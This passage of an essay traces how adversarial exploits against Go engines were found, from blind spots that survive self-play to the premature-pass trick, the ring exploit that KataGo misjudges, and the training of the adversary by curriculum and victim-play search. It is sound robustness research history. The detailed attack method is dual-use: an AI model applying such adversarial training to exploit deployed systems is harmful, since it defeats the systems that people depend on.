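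A player called moha explained in the thread how such an error can survive training. Suppose finding a good move takes 100,000 visits, but the engine uses only two or three thousand per move in self-play. The search then returns roughly what the policy network already suggested. Training corrects the network by the difference between its move probabilities and the search's shares of visits, so when the two match, nothing is corrected. The network keeps its mistake however many games it plays, unless a different search or position reveals the move.

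This was a nearly complete account of how blind spots persist, more than four years before the ring exploit appeared. Spight added that he had suggested long before that blind spots might be self-reinforcing. According to dfan, people had worried about self-play getting stuck until AlphaGo Zero "slaughtered all the top pros", and might have stopped worrying too soon. Spight replied, with a wink, that this was no problem if the goal was just to beat all humans. The exchange is useful evidence on deference because these players expected blind spots without knowing that the ring exploit was coming.

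The Black Hole did not become an exploit. By January 2021 a program called black_hole_v7 ranked third on the computer Go server, where programs play each other for ratings. In the thread *black hole* (2021), Wu judged that its owner had probably hard-coded the opening into a strong engine, perhaps a modified KataGo, and made up for the disadvantage with powerful hardware. He did not think it worth much attention. His explanation fits the 2018 game, in which the side playing the opening also had a much stronger engine. In tests by Tian, Ma and colleagues, ELF OpenGo had won 980 games and lost 18 against an April 2018 version of Leela Zero. But Wu was guessing about a private program, and its rating alone doesn't show whether its strength came from the opening or the hardware.

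### Positions from professional games

By 2020 Wu was using a general method to repair weaknesses instead of fixing them one at a time. He started some of KataGo's self-play training games from positions in existing game records. In certain positions he also attached a hint, a promising move that the search had to examine more deeply than usual. The engine still learned only from playing out the games and forming its own evaluation. In the experimental networks, between 5 and 10 percent of the training data came from games that started from such positions.

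Most of the added positions came from professional games in which the person had found a better move than KataGo's analysis, according to a player in *Potential rank inflation on OGS*. This is an efficient way to find mistakes that matter to people who study the game, but it can miss others. A position must first occur in a professional game, and notable rings rarely do. The analysis must then show that the person's move was better. If the engine misjudges the position both before and after that move, its own analysis may not reveal the error. The missed cut in the Black Hole game was easy to recognise because Leela Zero changed its evaluation as soon as the move was played. An error that lasts for many moves is harder to catch this way.

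KataGo's ordinary training included some randomness. Wu had the engine try an alternative move in 2.5 percent of positions and continue for one more move in a quarter of those cases. One in twenty of the alternative moves was completely random, which comes to one position in 800. In 5 percent of games, the engine picked the best of three to ten random moves early on, to produce unusual openings. These measures teach an engine to answer an isolated strange move, but they are unlikely to produce the long series of coordinated moves needed to surround an engine's stones from inside and outside.

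### Where the testers looked

Testers outside the project made similar choices. xela's ladder test used positions from a standard corner opening, and chut's trap began with a different one. *LeelaZero adventures on Fox* explains that Uberdude put Leela Zero on Fox, a Chinese Go server, to find out whether it was superhuman on moderate hardware. That experiment used network 157, one of the three that misread the failing ladder in xela's test. Games against ordinary opponents could measure the network's strength well and still miss such an error.

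The Black Hole games are the clearest exception, since someone deliberately chose an opening that the engine rated as nearly lost. But an engine chose the moves after the opening, and the players who studied the game asked which good moves Leela Zero had missed, not whether a series of bad moves could confuse it. Gailly, by contrast, had studied one program over many games in 1998 in order to beat it. This is harder against a superhuman engine, because a player who experiments with bad moves usually loses and learns little from the loss.

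This evidence suggests that the enthusiasts in these threads, at least, missed the blind spots more because of how they searched than because they deferred to the engines. They had copies of the engines, knew why blind spots could persist and spent evenings looking for them. But they were a small, self-selected group, and the threads don't show how many other players never tried because they thought it hopeless.

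### Early signs of the ring flaw

It is uncertain whether anyone noticed engines misjudging rings before November 2022. Wang and colleagues include rings in a list of known engine failures that draws largely on discussion with Wu. They say that they did not know of the weakness until after they had trained their adversary, and that it was not known that anyone could exploit it consistently. Wu or someone else may therefore have already seen an engine misjudge a ring. Wang and colleagues cite no earlier report, but they could easily have missed a remark in a forum or chat room.

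The closest dated warnings did not single out rings. The spectator who asked DeepMind about JueYi in 2017 described a lost capturing race, and Wu's 2019 list included large fights and unusual shapes. A ring in danger can involve all three at once. Someone who had seen an engine misjudge a ring would also have had to realise that an opponent could deliberately make the engine build one.

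## The premature pass: an exploit found more than once and dismissed

An engine that passes too early can lose a game it has practically won. By 2022, several people had found this flaw independently, including a cheater on a Go server and a group of DeepMind researchers. Unlike misread ladders and odd openings, it could decide nearly every game against a vulnerable engine. Most people who heard of it still regarded it as a quirk of scoring.

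### How passing loses a won game

Many computer programs use a strict scoring system called the Tromp-Taylor rules. Players get a point for each of their stones on the board and for each empty point in a region that touches only their stones. Empty regions that touch both colours count for nobody. Players do not remove dead stones before counting.

On a small board of 81 points, Black might close off a corner of 20 points while White controls the other 61 and has 15 stones there. A lone black stone inside White's area cannot escape. Two human players would remove it and count 61 points for White and 20 for Black.

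Under the strict rules, the black stone stays on the board if both players pass now. The 45 empty points in White's area are all connected, so each leads to the black stone as well as to white ones, and none counts. White scores only its 15 stones, and Black wins with 21.

White could have prevented this by capturing the black stone before passing. The capture takes four moves, which don't lower White's score because a point with a white stone on it counts the same as an empty point that White surrounds. KataGo's algorithm for proving stones dead doesn't prevent the loss, because it works only if the surrounding groups are already permanently safe, and large areas in the middle of a game rarely have such groups.

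### A cheat on the Online Go Server

A former moderator of the Online Go Server described an early case in the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS*. Around 2020 ("a couple years ago" in the post), a cheater found a way to get a bot to pass too soon and used it from several accounts. The moderator wrote to the bot's owner and got no answer for several days. By then a second person had started using the trick, so the moderator shut down all the related bots. The fix was fairly easy, and the bots returned after a few days.

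The moderator did not name the bots or say what the cheat wanted. The motive was most likely a higher rank, because the thread was about players inflating their ranks by beating bots. If so, that was enough reason for one person to find a flaw in an engine's play and for another to copy the exploit.

It may not have been quite the same flaw. Every rule set on that server includes a phase after the last pass in which the players agree on which stones are dead, so a stray stone should not have made the bot lose. The cheat may have interfered with that phase or made the bot pass while real points were still open. The moderator withheld the technical details, even in 2022, which was a sensible way to avoid more copycats but meant nobody else could check whether other engines had the same weakness.

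Another player in the same thread wrote, "Old news! I discovered this trick against leela zero over a year ago!" That would put the discovery in 2021 or earlier. The player gave no game record and ended the message with a laughing emoticon, so the claim is weak evidence, but it is still plausible because other players also knew that bots handled the end of a game badly. One remarked that some bots pass as soon as their opponent does, which leaves an odd position to score, and that he or she had not needed to train a neural network to find this out.

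The moderator's account does not contradict Wang and colleagues, who knew of no earlier use of KataGo's flaws, because the bots on the server may have been other programs. But the moderators' description of a very similar trick had never reached the researchers who studied such tricks.

### DeepMind's attack on its own copy of AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues at DeepMind trained an adversary against an agent and used the adversary's winnings as a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. Their work went through several versions, and the Go engine they attacked changed between versions.

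| Version | Opponent in Go | Result of the attack | What is known of the winning games |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | A player that moves at random | Wins almost every game | – |
| Early revision | A copy of AlphaZero, trained from scratch | A highly effective exploit at every search level tried | A final board and an explanation |
| 2022 | A different copy of AlphaZero | 90 percent wins without search, 65 percent at 800 visits | Very little |

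The early revision cites nothing later than 2020. If it dates from that year, a trained adversary had already beaten a strong AlphaZero-style engine about two years before the attack on KataGo. The engine's exact strength is hard to judge. Its policy network alone won every game against two older programs, Pachi with 100,000 simulations and GNU Go, but both play only at amateur level. The earlier attack used 68 of Google's specialised AI chips for one day.

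The adversary kept playing until the board was almost full. Then both sides passed, and the adversary won on the strict count. AlphaZero had predicted until the end that it would win. Timbers and colleagues guessed that boards like this had come up in self-play only at the very start of training, and that the network had since lost the ability to recognize them as losing.

They also explained why search did not prevent the mistake. The policy network gave passing a very low probability, so search hardly explored it until the end of the game. The value network then rated the pass a certain win, with an estimate of 1.0, which drew many visits to the move. Later visits reached the true result and lowered the average, in one instance to 0.23. But the pass had already received more visits than any other move, so an engine that plays its most visited move still passes.

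The chess experiment in the same revision shows how useful such a loophole is to an attacker. The adversary beat an early version of the engine, trained for 50,000 steps, but failed to beat any version trained for 100,000 or more. Timbers and colleagues believed it failed because it never won a first game to learn from. In Go, the scoring loophole probably provided those first wins.

For the 2022 version, Timbers' team attacked a stronger and better documented engine, from a 2021 paper by Schmid and colleagues. They told Wang and colleagues that its training had followed the original AlphaZero recipe exactly. DeepMind never released the engine, and it never played KataGo or a person, so Wang's team could only estimate its strength at 800 visits through chains of other results. They placed it among the top 300 players in the world when they started from GNU Go's amateur rank, between the top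 100 and near-superhuman when they started from Pachi's rank, and slightly above Lee Sedol when they started from his match with AlphaGo. The attack's 65 percent win rate therefore came against an engine of at least professional strength, and possibly a superhuman one.

The 2022 version hardly describes those games, so the adversary may have won them with the same scoring trick or in some other way.

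The attack got little attention, probably in large part because of how DeepMind's team presented it. They proposed a new measure of exploitability, tested it largely on poker, and explained the Go exploit in an appendix with a picture of one finished game. They also raised the main objection themselves, that people would remove the dead stones and count the game as a win for AlphaZero. Nobody outside DeepMind could run the engine to investigate further. Timbers and colleagues noted that developers could use the method to find and fix an agent's weaknesses, but in the early revision they reported no attempt to fix this one and attack again.

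### The attack on KataGo

Wang and colleagues' first adversary came to exploit the same weakness. It secured one corner and let KataGo take the rest of the board, except for some scattered adversary stones that KataGo could easily have captured. KataGo then passed, often around move 150. The adversary passed too and won under the strict count.

This exploit won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's strongest network playing without search. Training the adversary took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, which a hobbyist could have managed. That is about 0.13 percent of the computation used to train the network it beat.

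In the 250 games that Wang and colleagues examined closely, KataGo passed and lost in 247 and won the other three, in which it did not pass. After its last move before the end, it estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5 percent and its winning margin at about 135 points on average, although it was one pass away from losing by about 86. The adversary's own network, which had trained on such positions, predicted the results almost perfectly, so a network of this type can learn to judge them.

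Search protected KataGo well. At eight visits per move, the adversary still won 88 percent of games if it simulated KataGo's search at every turn, which is slow, and 15 percent if it did not. At 16 visits even the slow variant won only 8 percent, and from 32 visits the exploit stopped working, probably because two passes end the game, so a search that follows them uses the actual score instead of the network's estimate. The November 2022 abstract, which a player quoted in *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, had reported more than 80 percent wins at 64 visits. The lower figures in the final version come from an adversary trained only against KataGo without search, so the two sets of results probably describe different adversaries.

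Wang and colleagues also wrote several simple programs that needed no training and passed only when a pass would win. One played random moves as close to the edge of the board as it could. When it had White, it won 45 percent of its games against the strongest network without search, mostly because White receives bonus points for moving second. An older KataGo network, from about a quarter of the way through training, lost every game without search to both the edge program and a program that chose its moves completely at random. With four or more visits per move, neither network had much trouble with any of these programs.

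These results nearly rule out a lack of tools as the reason the premature pass was not better known. Anyone who had run a random player against that older network under strict rules would have seen the engine lose. But few people had a reason to use this setup. Players who wanted a strong opponent or good analysis turned search on, and players on servers mostly used rules that remove dead stones.

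A person could also use the trick under some conditions. One member of the team, a near-beginner weaker than 20 kyu, copied the adversary's style against a KataGo bot that held an 8 dan rank on the KGS Go Server and played without search. The beginner won by 18.5 points by the strict count. A setting let this bot pass as people do, without capturing dead stones first. The same person could not make the trick work with the settings the team used for its main experiments, but the trained adversary could, so it had learned something beyond what a beginner could pick up from watching its games.

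### "Winning on some technicality"

The player who started the forum thread in November 2022 worried that people would use the attack to inflate their ranks. Others soon tested an example game and found that the Online Go Server correctly scored it as a win for KataGo under Chinese rules. The replies then became dismissive. One player argued that the researchers "just beat the server, or the ruleset" and were "winning on some technicality". Another compared the trick to the "defeat by boredom" that beginners had inflicted on them, and one wondered whether the whole thing was a prank. The player who started the thread agreed that it was not really a win. These reactions come from the opening posts of one thread in a small community, so they don't show what professionals or most KataGo users thought.

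The objection has some force. KataGo's assessment of who was ahead was correct in any sense that matters to a person. The researchers conceded on their website, which a player quoted in the thread, that KataGo's confidence was right "in a way", since it could easily have captured most of the adversary's stones. Its mistake was to stop playing, which a student using KataGo to review games would never have noticed.

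The player who spoke of a technicality was wrong, however, to assume that KataGo "basically isn't set up for" strict scoring. As Wang and colleagues replied, KataGo had trained under the Tromp-Taylor rules, and they had configured it to play by them. They had also left the setting for human-like passing off. Under those rules, KataGo threw away games in which it was far ahead. Wu confirmed the flaw independently.

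The people in these exchanges accepted that KataGo had lost but decided that such a loss did not count. That judgment could delay the discovery of a deeper flaw as effectively as refusing to believe the result out of deference to KataGo, since it gives people no reason to ask what else the same method might find. One player was more optimistic and suggested running automated tools to find weaknesses in bots instead of searching by hand.

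### The rule that stopped it

Another player in the thread guessed that the problem could be fixed simply by making KataGo play on until it had captured every stone it counts as dead. Wang and colleagues added a similar rule, which forbids KataGo to pass unless it has no legal moves left or can only play inside territory that is already permanently safe. An existing algorithm in KataGo's code identifies such territory by checking that the surrounding groups would survive even if their owner never answered another move. With this rule, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

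The fix made the engine slightly weaker. The version with the rule won about 46 percent of its games against the version without it. It also kept playing when the result was beyond doubt, which annoys human opponents. The player who called the attack a technicality had predicted this and added that such an engine would be less useful for analysis.

The rule also created a new flaw. In a position called a seki, two groups share their last liberties, and whoever plays there first loses stones. Wang and colleagues show a game in which KataGo is ahead by 8.5 points with only a seki left to play. It could win by passing, but the rule forces it to play into the seki, and it loses by 25.5 points. One of their adversaries learned to set up such positions consistently, but it lost when KataGo played without the rule.

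The rule mattered most because it led the next adversary to a different exploit. An adversary's training rewards only wins, so once one trick wins nearly every game, training does little to push the adversary toward others. Wang and colleagues had designed the rule partly to check that passing really caused the losses. They then kept it on and trained a new adversary by the same basic method, and this one found the ring exploit. Finding it took about 109 times as much computation as finding the passing exploit, but the ring exploit still worked against heavy search and under human scoring.

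DeepMind's team may have been in the same position two years earlier. Their adversary beat an engine of the same family at every search level they tried, and the first exploit it found was about scoring. If they had blocked that exploit and continued, they might have found the ring flaw around 2020. This is far from certain, because one day on 68 chips was probably much too little for the second search, and nobody has reported whether their copy of AlphaZero misjudged rings.

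## Rings of connected stones: what the engines misjudge and why

The ring exploit targets what Wang and colleagues call a cyclic group, a large group of connected stones that forms a ring around other stones. The engine rates such a group as safe when it is in danger, usually until it is too late to save it.

### The exploit on the board

Wang and colleagues annotate a typical game, in which the adversary played White and KataGo used 1,600 visits per move. The adversary opened with poor moves, and before move 10 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90 percent. A strong human would also have preferred KataGo's position. At move 20 the adversary began to build a small square of stones in one quarter of the board, and most players would call that group dead. Elsewhere it stayed close to the edges and let KataGo take the centre.

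From move 74, the adversary spent more than a hundred moves surrounding KataGo's stones from the outside, while KataGo's stones around the small square linked up into a ring. Just before move 189, KataGo could still have rescued the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. Wang and colleagues think even someone who had played for only a few months might have found that move. KataGo played elsewhere, and the adversary closed the last way out. The game continued for another 109 moves, but KataGo had no chance of recovering.

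Kellin Pelrine followed the same plan by hand against KataGo at 100,000 visits. Pelrine's inner group was in place by move 36. At move 95, KataGo's best move also filled the gap in the ring, which completed the trap. Pelrine had surrounded the ring by move 122. By move 210 the ring could not be saved, and KataGo resigned.

The method in *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* uses an inner group with just enough space to live. A living group is safer for the attacker than a dead one because the engine cannot capture it to save the ring. The outer encirclement can be loose. In another of Pelrine's wins, it had many defects, and the engine exploited none of them.

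Whether the attack wins the game depends on one capture. *Cyclic attack*, a page of sample games on FAR AI's website, includes eight games against KataGo at ten million visits. The adversary won six by 89.5 to 167.5 points, on a board of 361 points, and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5.

### Wu's explanation

A convolutional network passes information only between neighbouring points, so it needs many layers to count a large group's liberties. In comments under the same explainer, David Wu suggested that the network learns to pass running totals along the stones. At each stone, it would add that stone's liberties to the total arriving from the east and pass the sum west, and it would do the same in every other direction.

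In a simplified version, where each liberty touches only one stone, the total that stone i passes to its neighbour j is

m(i→j) = ℓ(i) + Σ m(k→i)

Here ℓ(i) is the number of liberties at stone i, and the sum runs over all of i's neighbours in the group except j. The network's estimate at a stone is the stone's own liberties plus all the totals that reach it. If the group contains no ring, every path ends, so the network counts each liberty once and the estimate is correct. In a ring, the totals keep circulating, so the network counts the same liberties again.

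Suppose 16 stones form the outline of a five-by-five square and have four liberties, one at each corner stone. Cutting the link between two neighbouring stones, without changing any liberties, turns the ring into a chain. The table gives the estimate at the stone halfway along the chain and at the same stone in the ring.

| Steps of passing | Estimate in the chain | Estimate in the ring | True liberties |
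|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 16 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 24 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 32 | 4 | 16 | 4 |

After eight steps, the totals together have covered the ring once, and the estimate of four liberties is still right. Every eight steps after that add four liberties that do not exist. In a capturing race against a group with six liberties, the ring is behind by two but appears to be ahead from the sixteenth step on. A real network would not produce exactly these numbers, because training adjusts each layer separately, but any rule of this kind overestimates the ring's liberties.

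A correct rule would have to keep track of which stones it had already counted. Wu compared the network's error to a common programming mistake, in which code that follows links without recording where it has been works on branching structures but fails on loops. Keeping that record uses some of the network's capacity, and Wu argued that training put little pressure on the network to do so because the simpler rule worked in more than 99.9 percent of games. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, cause no trouble because a few layers are enough to cover them and they appear constantly in training.

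Wu was more than 70 percent confident that this was broadly right, even if some details were wrong.

### Evidence for the explanation

The best evidence comes from changing a position as little as possible. Wu took many positions that KataGo misjudged and broke the ring while keeping the inner group surrounded. The misjudgment disappeared, whether the ring's liberties lay outside it or between it and the inner group. Wang and colleagues did the same with a position from one of Pelrine's games by changing the colour of a single stone. This shifted the score by at most one point and didn't change any group's liberties or the best next moves, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently.

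These edits rule out a rival explanation from *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, where a player wondered whether KataGo mistook the inside of the ring for an eye and overlooked the opposing group there. That group was still there after the edits, yet KataGo judged the position correctly. The edits also answer an objection from the explainer's author that KataGo solves simpler problems with liberties inside a group. Wu replied that the hypothesis predicted this, since those problems contain no large ring.

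Wang and colleagues also compared the network's activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer computes, for positions with and without a closed ring. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the entire board. The same channels stood out in a hand-made position and in one from a real game. They differed less when the ring was safe anyway, and showed nothing unusual when the change involved a ring that was already broken. The error may start earlier, though, because the versions of KataGo from before and after training on ring positions began to differ sharply around layer 21. The network responds to whether a ring is closed, but nobody has shown that these channels hold a count of liberties.

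Wu's tests of Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, which different teams had trained, indicate that the misjudgment is probably not an accident of KataGo's training. A video on the Chinese site Bilibili shows the same misjudgment in Golaxy and FineArt, two closed Chinese engines. FineArt is the English name of JueYi, Tencent's engine. In 2017 a spectator told DeepMind about capturing races that JueYi had lost, but nobody has established whether those losses involved rings.

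KataGo also misjudged some rings with a stone missing, which fits the simple counting rule less well because the count should have ended. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network probably still treats such a group as a ring. That would make sense if it had learned to treat stones as connected when the opponent can't easily separate them.

### Engines with a different kind of network

If convolution caused the problem, a network without it should have been safer. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, each layer can combine information from anywhere on the board, so the network does not have to pass totals from neighbour to neighbour. In early 2023 Wu said he had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

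Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained a Go engine with a vision transformer network through self-play. They estimated that it reached the level of top professionals at 32,768 visits per move, and it won two of three games against professionals. At 512 visits per move, it still lost 2.5 percent of its games to the adversary that had trained only against KataGo. An engine this strong should almost never lose to such a weak player. After further training against the new engine, the adversary won 78 percent of games against it at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the engine by hand, in a game shown on FAR AI's page *Vision transformer*.

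The transformer misjudged rings even on 11-by-11 boards, smaller than any on which the original adversary beat KataGo, so long distances across the board are not the whole problem. Tseng and colleagues concluded that convolution was not the cause, though they could not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better. They suspected that self-play was the cause, because playing only an identical opponent gives an engine little incentive to explore.

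A later experiment suggests that self-play is not the only cause. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two small networks on a million games between strong human players, without any self-play. One was purely convolutional, and the other mixed convolutional and transformer layers. Both played the adversary 720 times from 24 openings with a ring already on the board. The convolutional network lost 70 percent of its games, and the mixed network lost 24 percent.

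The architecture therefore affects how badly a network misjudges rings, but neither convolution nor self-play is necessary for the flaw. Large rings are rare in the games used for all three kinds of training. This is consistent with the broader part of Wu's explanation, that a network learns a rule that works almost everywhere because its training games contain too few of the exceptions. Wu's more specific idea, that neighbours pass on liberty counts, is still plausible for convolutional engines. A transformer could also learn a rule that fails on rings, but nobody has worked out which rule it uses.

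Wu was more cautious in a later interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, saying that people were "not entirely sure why" networks make this mistake. He pointed to a second rule that fails for rings. An eye is usually false, meaning it gives no lasting protection, if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it, because the opponent can then cut off some of the stones around it. In a ring, those stones are also connected through the rest of the ring, so an eye that looks false can be real. Players call a living group of this kind a two-headed dragon, and people also misjudge it until someone explains it.

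The false-eye rule would make a living group look dead if an engine applied it to a ring. The exploit depends on the opposite error, so overcounting explains it better. But the false-eye rule suggests why a single correction may not be enough. After KataGo began to train on rings, it went through a phase of rating many living rings in Wu's test positions as dead.

### Why self-play did not correct the error

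Wu estimated from experience, not from a count, that large, vulnerable rings arise in fewer than 0.1 percent of games. The effect of adding such positions to KataGo's training supports his estimate. From mid-December 2022, about 0.08 percent of self-play games started with a ring on the board, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. Within two months, KataGo's evaluations of many ring positions had changed dramatically. If rings had already arisen naturally in close to 0.1 percent of games, the first additions would have less than doubled their number. The natural rate was therefore probably well below 0.1 percent, although Wu's hand-picked examples may also have taught the network more per game than natural ones would.

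Even when a ring did form in self-play, the network often learned nothing from it. Wu noted in a forum post, under the name lightvector, that some rings have enough liberties or eyes to live anyway (*Ars Technica article about go*). In those cases the faulty rule gives the right answer.

When the ring was in danger during self-play, both sides rated it as safe, so the owner didn't defend it and the opponent didn't attack it. The ring usually survived and its owner won as predicted. Self-play could correct the error only when the opponent captured such a ring more or less by accident. Bill Spight had suspected the same mutual blindness in ladders.

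Wu pointed out in the *Potential rank inflation* thread that a player who loses a large group in such an accident reviews the game, tries other moves and looks for the cause. KataGo's training, by contrast, uses only the moves, the search results and the outcome. One surprising loss among thousands of ordinary games therefore changes the network very little.

### What theory promises about self-play

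Wang and colleagues knew that KataGo must have weak spots, because nobody can compute perfect play on a full board, but they expected self-play to have removed those that were easy to find. Convergence proofs for idealised self-play partly supported this expectation. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, the proofs show that idealised self-play leads to a Nash equilibrium in games without hidden information where one side's gain is the other's loss. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

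If each new version of a player is the best possible reply to the previous one, and the versions eventually stop changing, then the last version is the best reply to itself, so no opponent can do better against it than a copy of itself. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) proves this but also gives a counterexample in which the versions never settle, even though the game has no hidden information. The versions are guaranteed to settle if each reply is best in every position, including those the two players never reach.

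Real self-play doesn't meet that condition. A new version of KataGo gets better at the positions that arise in its own games, which hardly ever include vulnerable rings. It also isn't the best possible reply to the previous version, because training makes small changes based on a limited search. The attack on KataGo therefore didn't surprise some researchers who study systems of several learning agents. According to a member of Wang's team, they regard the failure of simple self-play to produce unexploitable players as "textbook level material".

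The same effect appears in an experiment with much smaller games, where exploitability can be measured. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) describes a version of the card game Goofspiel in which players must first walk across a grid to choose an action. Ordinary self-play reached low exploitability without the grid, but with the grid it failed to learn how to reach some of the squares, and its exploitability stalled at a much higher level. Starting some games from positions nearer those squares lowered exploitability. Wu used the same remedy for rings, though the comparison is loose because Goofspiel hides information and Go does not.

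*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) cites Trudeau and Bowling, who found that self-play from the opening position gives weak guidance about important positions deep in a game. It also cites Zhou and Riis, who in 2022 distinguished a champion, which beats its opponents, from an expert, which plays correctly everywhere. Matches against professionals had shown only that Go engines were champions, not that they were experts.

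### Confident until the last moves

In most of the games it lost to the adversary, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent until just before the capture, often until the last move. In some games the estimate swung wildly before it settled on a loss. The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly and were less extreme, which shows that a network trained on such games can evaluate them.

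More search corrected some of KataGo's mistakes, but not all. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost to an early version of the adversary and found the last position in each where KataGo could still have won. With 1,600 visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all ten. With 5,000 visits it found a winning move in two, and with 500,000 in eight. In five positions from the fully trained adversary's wins against KataGo at a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

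This made the flaw hard to notice for anyone who used an engine to review games. Review software typically marks a mistake where the engine's estimate drops. If a player lost a ring, the drop would come at the capture or just before it, perhaps dozens of moves after the real error, and the player would learn only that the last few moves were bad. If the opponent missed the chance to capture, the estimate would never drop. A player who suspected danger and checked a defensive move with the engine would probably see it rated as a wasted turn. Players could therefore miss the flaw without being unusually deferential to the engine, because the tool they used to check their judgment made the same error.

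A test with a known answer avoids the problem. Anyone who sets up a doomed ring and reads the network's estimate can see the error within seconds, and Wu had done so before the adversary existed. In a forum post written soon after the exploit became public, he said he had tested ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero "a couple years ago" and both had great trouble with rings. He added that people had found that engines often misjudged two-headed dragons, just as they did ladders, and that the adversary was the first program to play for such positions automatically.

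The post is a recollection and includes no record of the tests, but it is specific and comes from the person best placed to know. It answers a question that Wang and colleagues' list of known failures left open, because it shows that at least one expert, Wu, knew by about 2020 that engines misjudged rings. Neither the rarity of rings nor the engines' false confidence had hidden the blind spot from Wu. But for the next two years there was no evidence that a much weaker player could make an engine build a ring, surround it and win almost every time.

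## The trained adversary: how the ring exploit was found

Wu had known since about 2020 that engines misjudged rings, but Wang's team had not heard of the weakness when it built its adversary. The adversary started from random play, had no instructions about rings, and learned only from whether it won.

### A position made by hand

The idea for the project came from a single board position. Michael Dennis, who had also worked on the 2019 robot experiments, arranged several columns of black stones with gaps between them and a large white group on the right. Black can always win from this position by following one rule. If White plays between two black groups, Black responds by connecting them, and otherwise Black connects any two that are still separate. The joined columns then surround the white group, and Black captures it.

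A novice who knew the rule would not miss a reply, but when KataGo played both sides of this position, Black lost 40 percent of the games. The team suspects that the task is hard because it is long, since Black loses after a single missed reply.

Anyone with a copy of KataGo could have run this test from 2019 on. However, the position looks nothing like a real game, and an opponent would never let it arise. The test showed that KataGo could fail at something simple, but not how to beat it from an empty board. To find a way to do that, the team trained an adversary.

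### How the training works

The team replaced one side of ordinary self-play with a fixed copy of KataGo, so only the adversary learned. Gleave and colleagues had set out the mathematics of this for their robots. Suppose T(s, a, v) gives the next state of the game when the adversary does a and the victim does v in state s. If the victim's strategy π never changes, the adversary faces

T′(s, a) = T(s, a, v), with v drawn from π(s)

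This leaves a one-player problem. The strategy that solves it is the best reply to this particular victim and may not work against other opponents.

The network learned only from the adversary's own turns. If it had also learned from KataGo's turns, part of the training would have taught it to imitate a strong Go player.

The team also changed the tree search. At its own turns in the tree, the adversary chooses moves by the same kind of score that KataGo uses. At KataGo's turns, the search samples a reply from KataGo's policy network. An ordinary search assumes that the opponent will find the best reply, so it rejects any trap that can be refuted. If KataGo's policy network gives the refutation a probability of 2 percent, the modified search samples it in about one visit in fifty and rates the trap highly. The search leaves positions with KataGo to move out of its averages unless the game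 has ended, because the adversary's network has never learned to evaluate them.

Gleave and colleagues assume only that the attacker can give KataGo a board position and get back a move that it might play, which is possible with any engine that people can run. The attacker does not need to inspect the network. But the full training run took about a million games, so occasional games on a public server would not have been enough.

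The adversary's network started with random values. In the robot experiments, Gleave and colleagues had expected a random start to help because it is probably far from the strategies that self-play has settled on. A copy of KataGo would initially evaluate rings as KataGo does, so its evaluations would give it no reason to attack one. The team started one run from an early KataGo network, and that run led to the seki trick instead of the ring exploit, but one run is not enough to show that the starting point made the difference.

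A random player would lose every game against a superhuman engine and learn nothing, so the team arranged the victims in a curriculum of 28 steps. The first 11 were KataGo networks from successive stages of its training, playing without search. The other 17 used the newest of these networks with increasing amounts of search, from 2 visits per move to 131,072. The adversary moved to the next step when it won more than half of its games against a victim without search, or three quarters against a victim with search.

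Most of the remaining settings came from KataGo's own training program. The adversary's network had 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the newest victim's, and each evaluation took about 2 percent as much computation. Generating the games took most of the computation used in training, and the amount rose steeply as the victims searched more.

### What the adversary learned, and when

The adversary won in other ways before it learned the ring exploit. The team's Go expert, Kellin Pelrine, sampled games from each stage of training and found a succession of methods. Early on, the adversary beat the weakest victim by capturing stones that the victim had misjudged, but it followed no plan that a person could describe.

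After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was regularly beating the newest KataGo network playing without search. It got KataGo to build one huge group with few liberties, then surrounded the group with single stones that KataGo could capture and with points that both sides could keep recapturing. KataGo often filled one of its own last two liberties to connect two groups, and the adversary captured everything on the next move. The huge group sometimes formed a ring, but usually did not.

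This method almost never worked against KataGo at 4,096 visits, because even a modest search finds a capture that is only a move or two away. From about 270 million training steps the adversary mostly attacked rings, but it needed nearly 500 million before it could consistently beat an opponent that searched. Pelrine found that in its wins against 4,096 visits, KataGo's last chance to save the game came at least three moves before the capture. A later comparison covered 25 wins by an older adversary and 25 by the final one against KataGo at ten million visits. The gap averaged 6.4 moves in the older adversary's wins and 8.4 in the final one's.

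The curriculum therefore affected which exploit the team found. If training had stopped with victims that did not search, the adversary would have learned a trick that a little search defeats, much like the premature pass. Training against the later victims favored traps whose consequences lay further ahead, and KataGo's error about rings lasts long enough for such traps to work.

While the adversary improved against strong victims, it got worse against the weakest one. Pelrine thought that this early network also failed to detect the trap, but that it made many defensive captures when it was already far ahead, as human beginners do, and some of these happened to save the large group.

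### How often it won

The table shows the results for the finished adversary, which always used 600 visits per move.

| Opponent | Opponent's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo with the rule against early passing | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| KataGo with the rule against early passing | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| KataGo without the rule | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
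| KataGo | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| KataGo | 10 million | 50 | 72% |
| Leela Zero | Up to 40,000 | 132 | 6.1% |
| ELF OpenGo | 80,000 | 142 | 3.5% |

The exploit does not depend on the rule, since the results at 4,096 visits were similar with and without it. The figures for heavy search are less precise because they come from only 50 games each. At ten million visits, the true win rate could plausibly be between about 58 and 84 percent. That setting takes more than an hour per move even on expensive home hardware.

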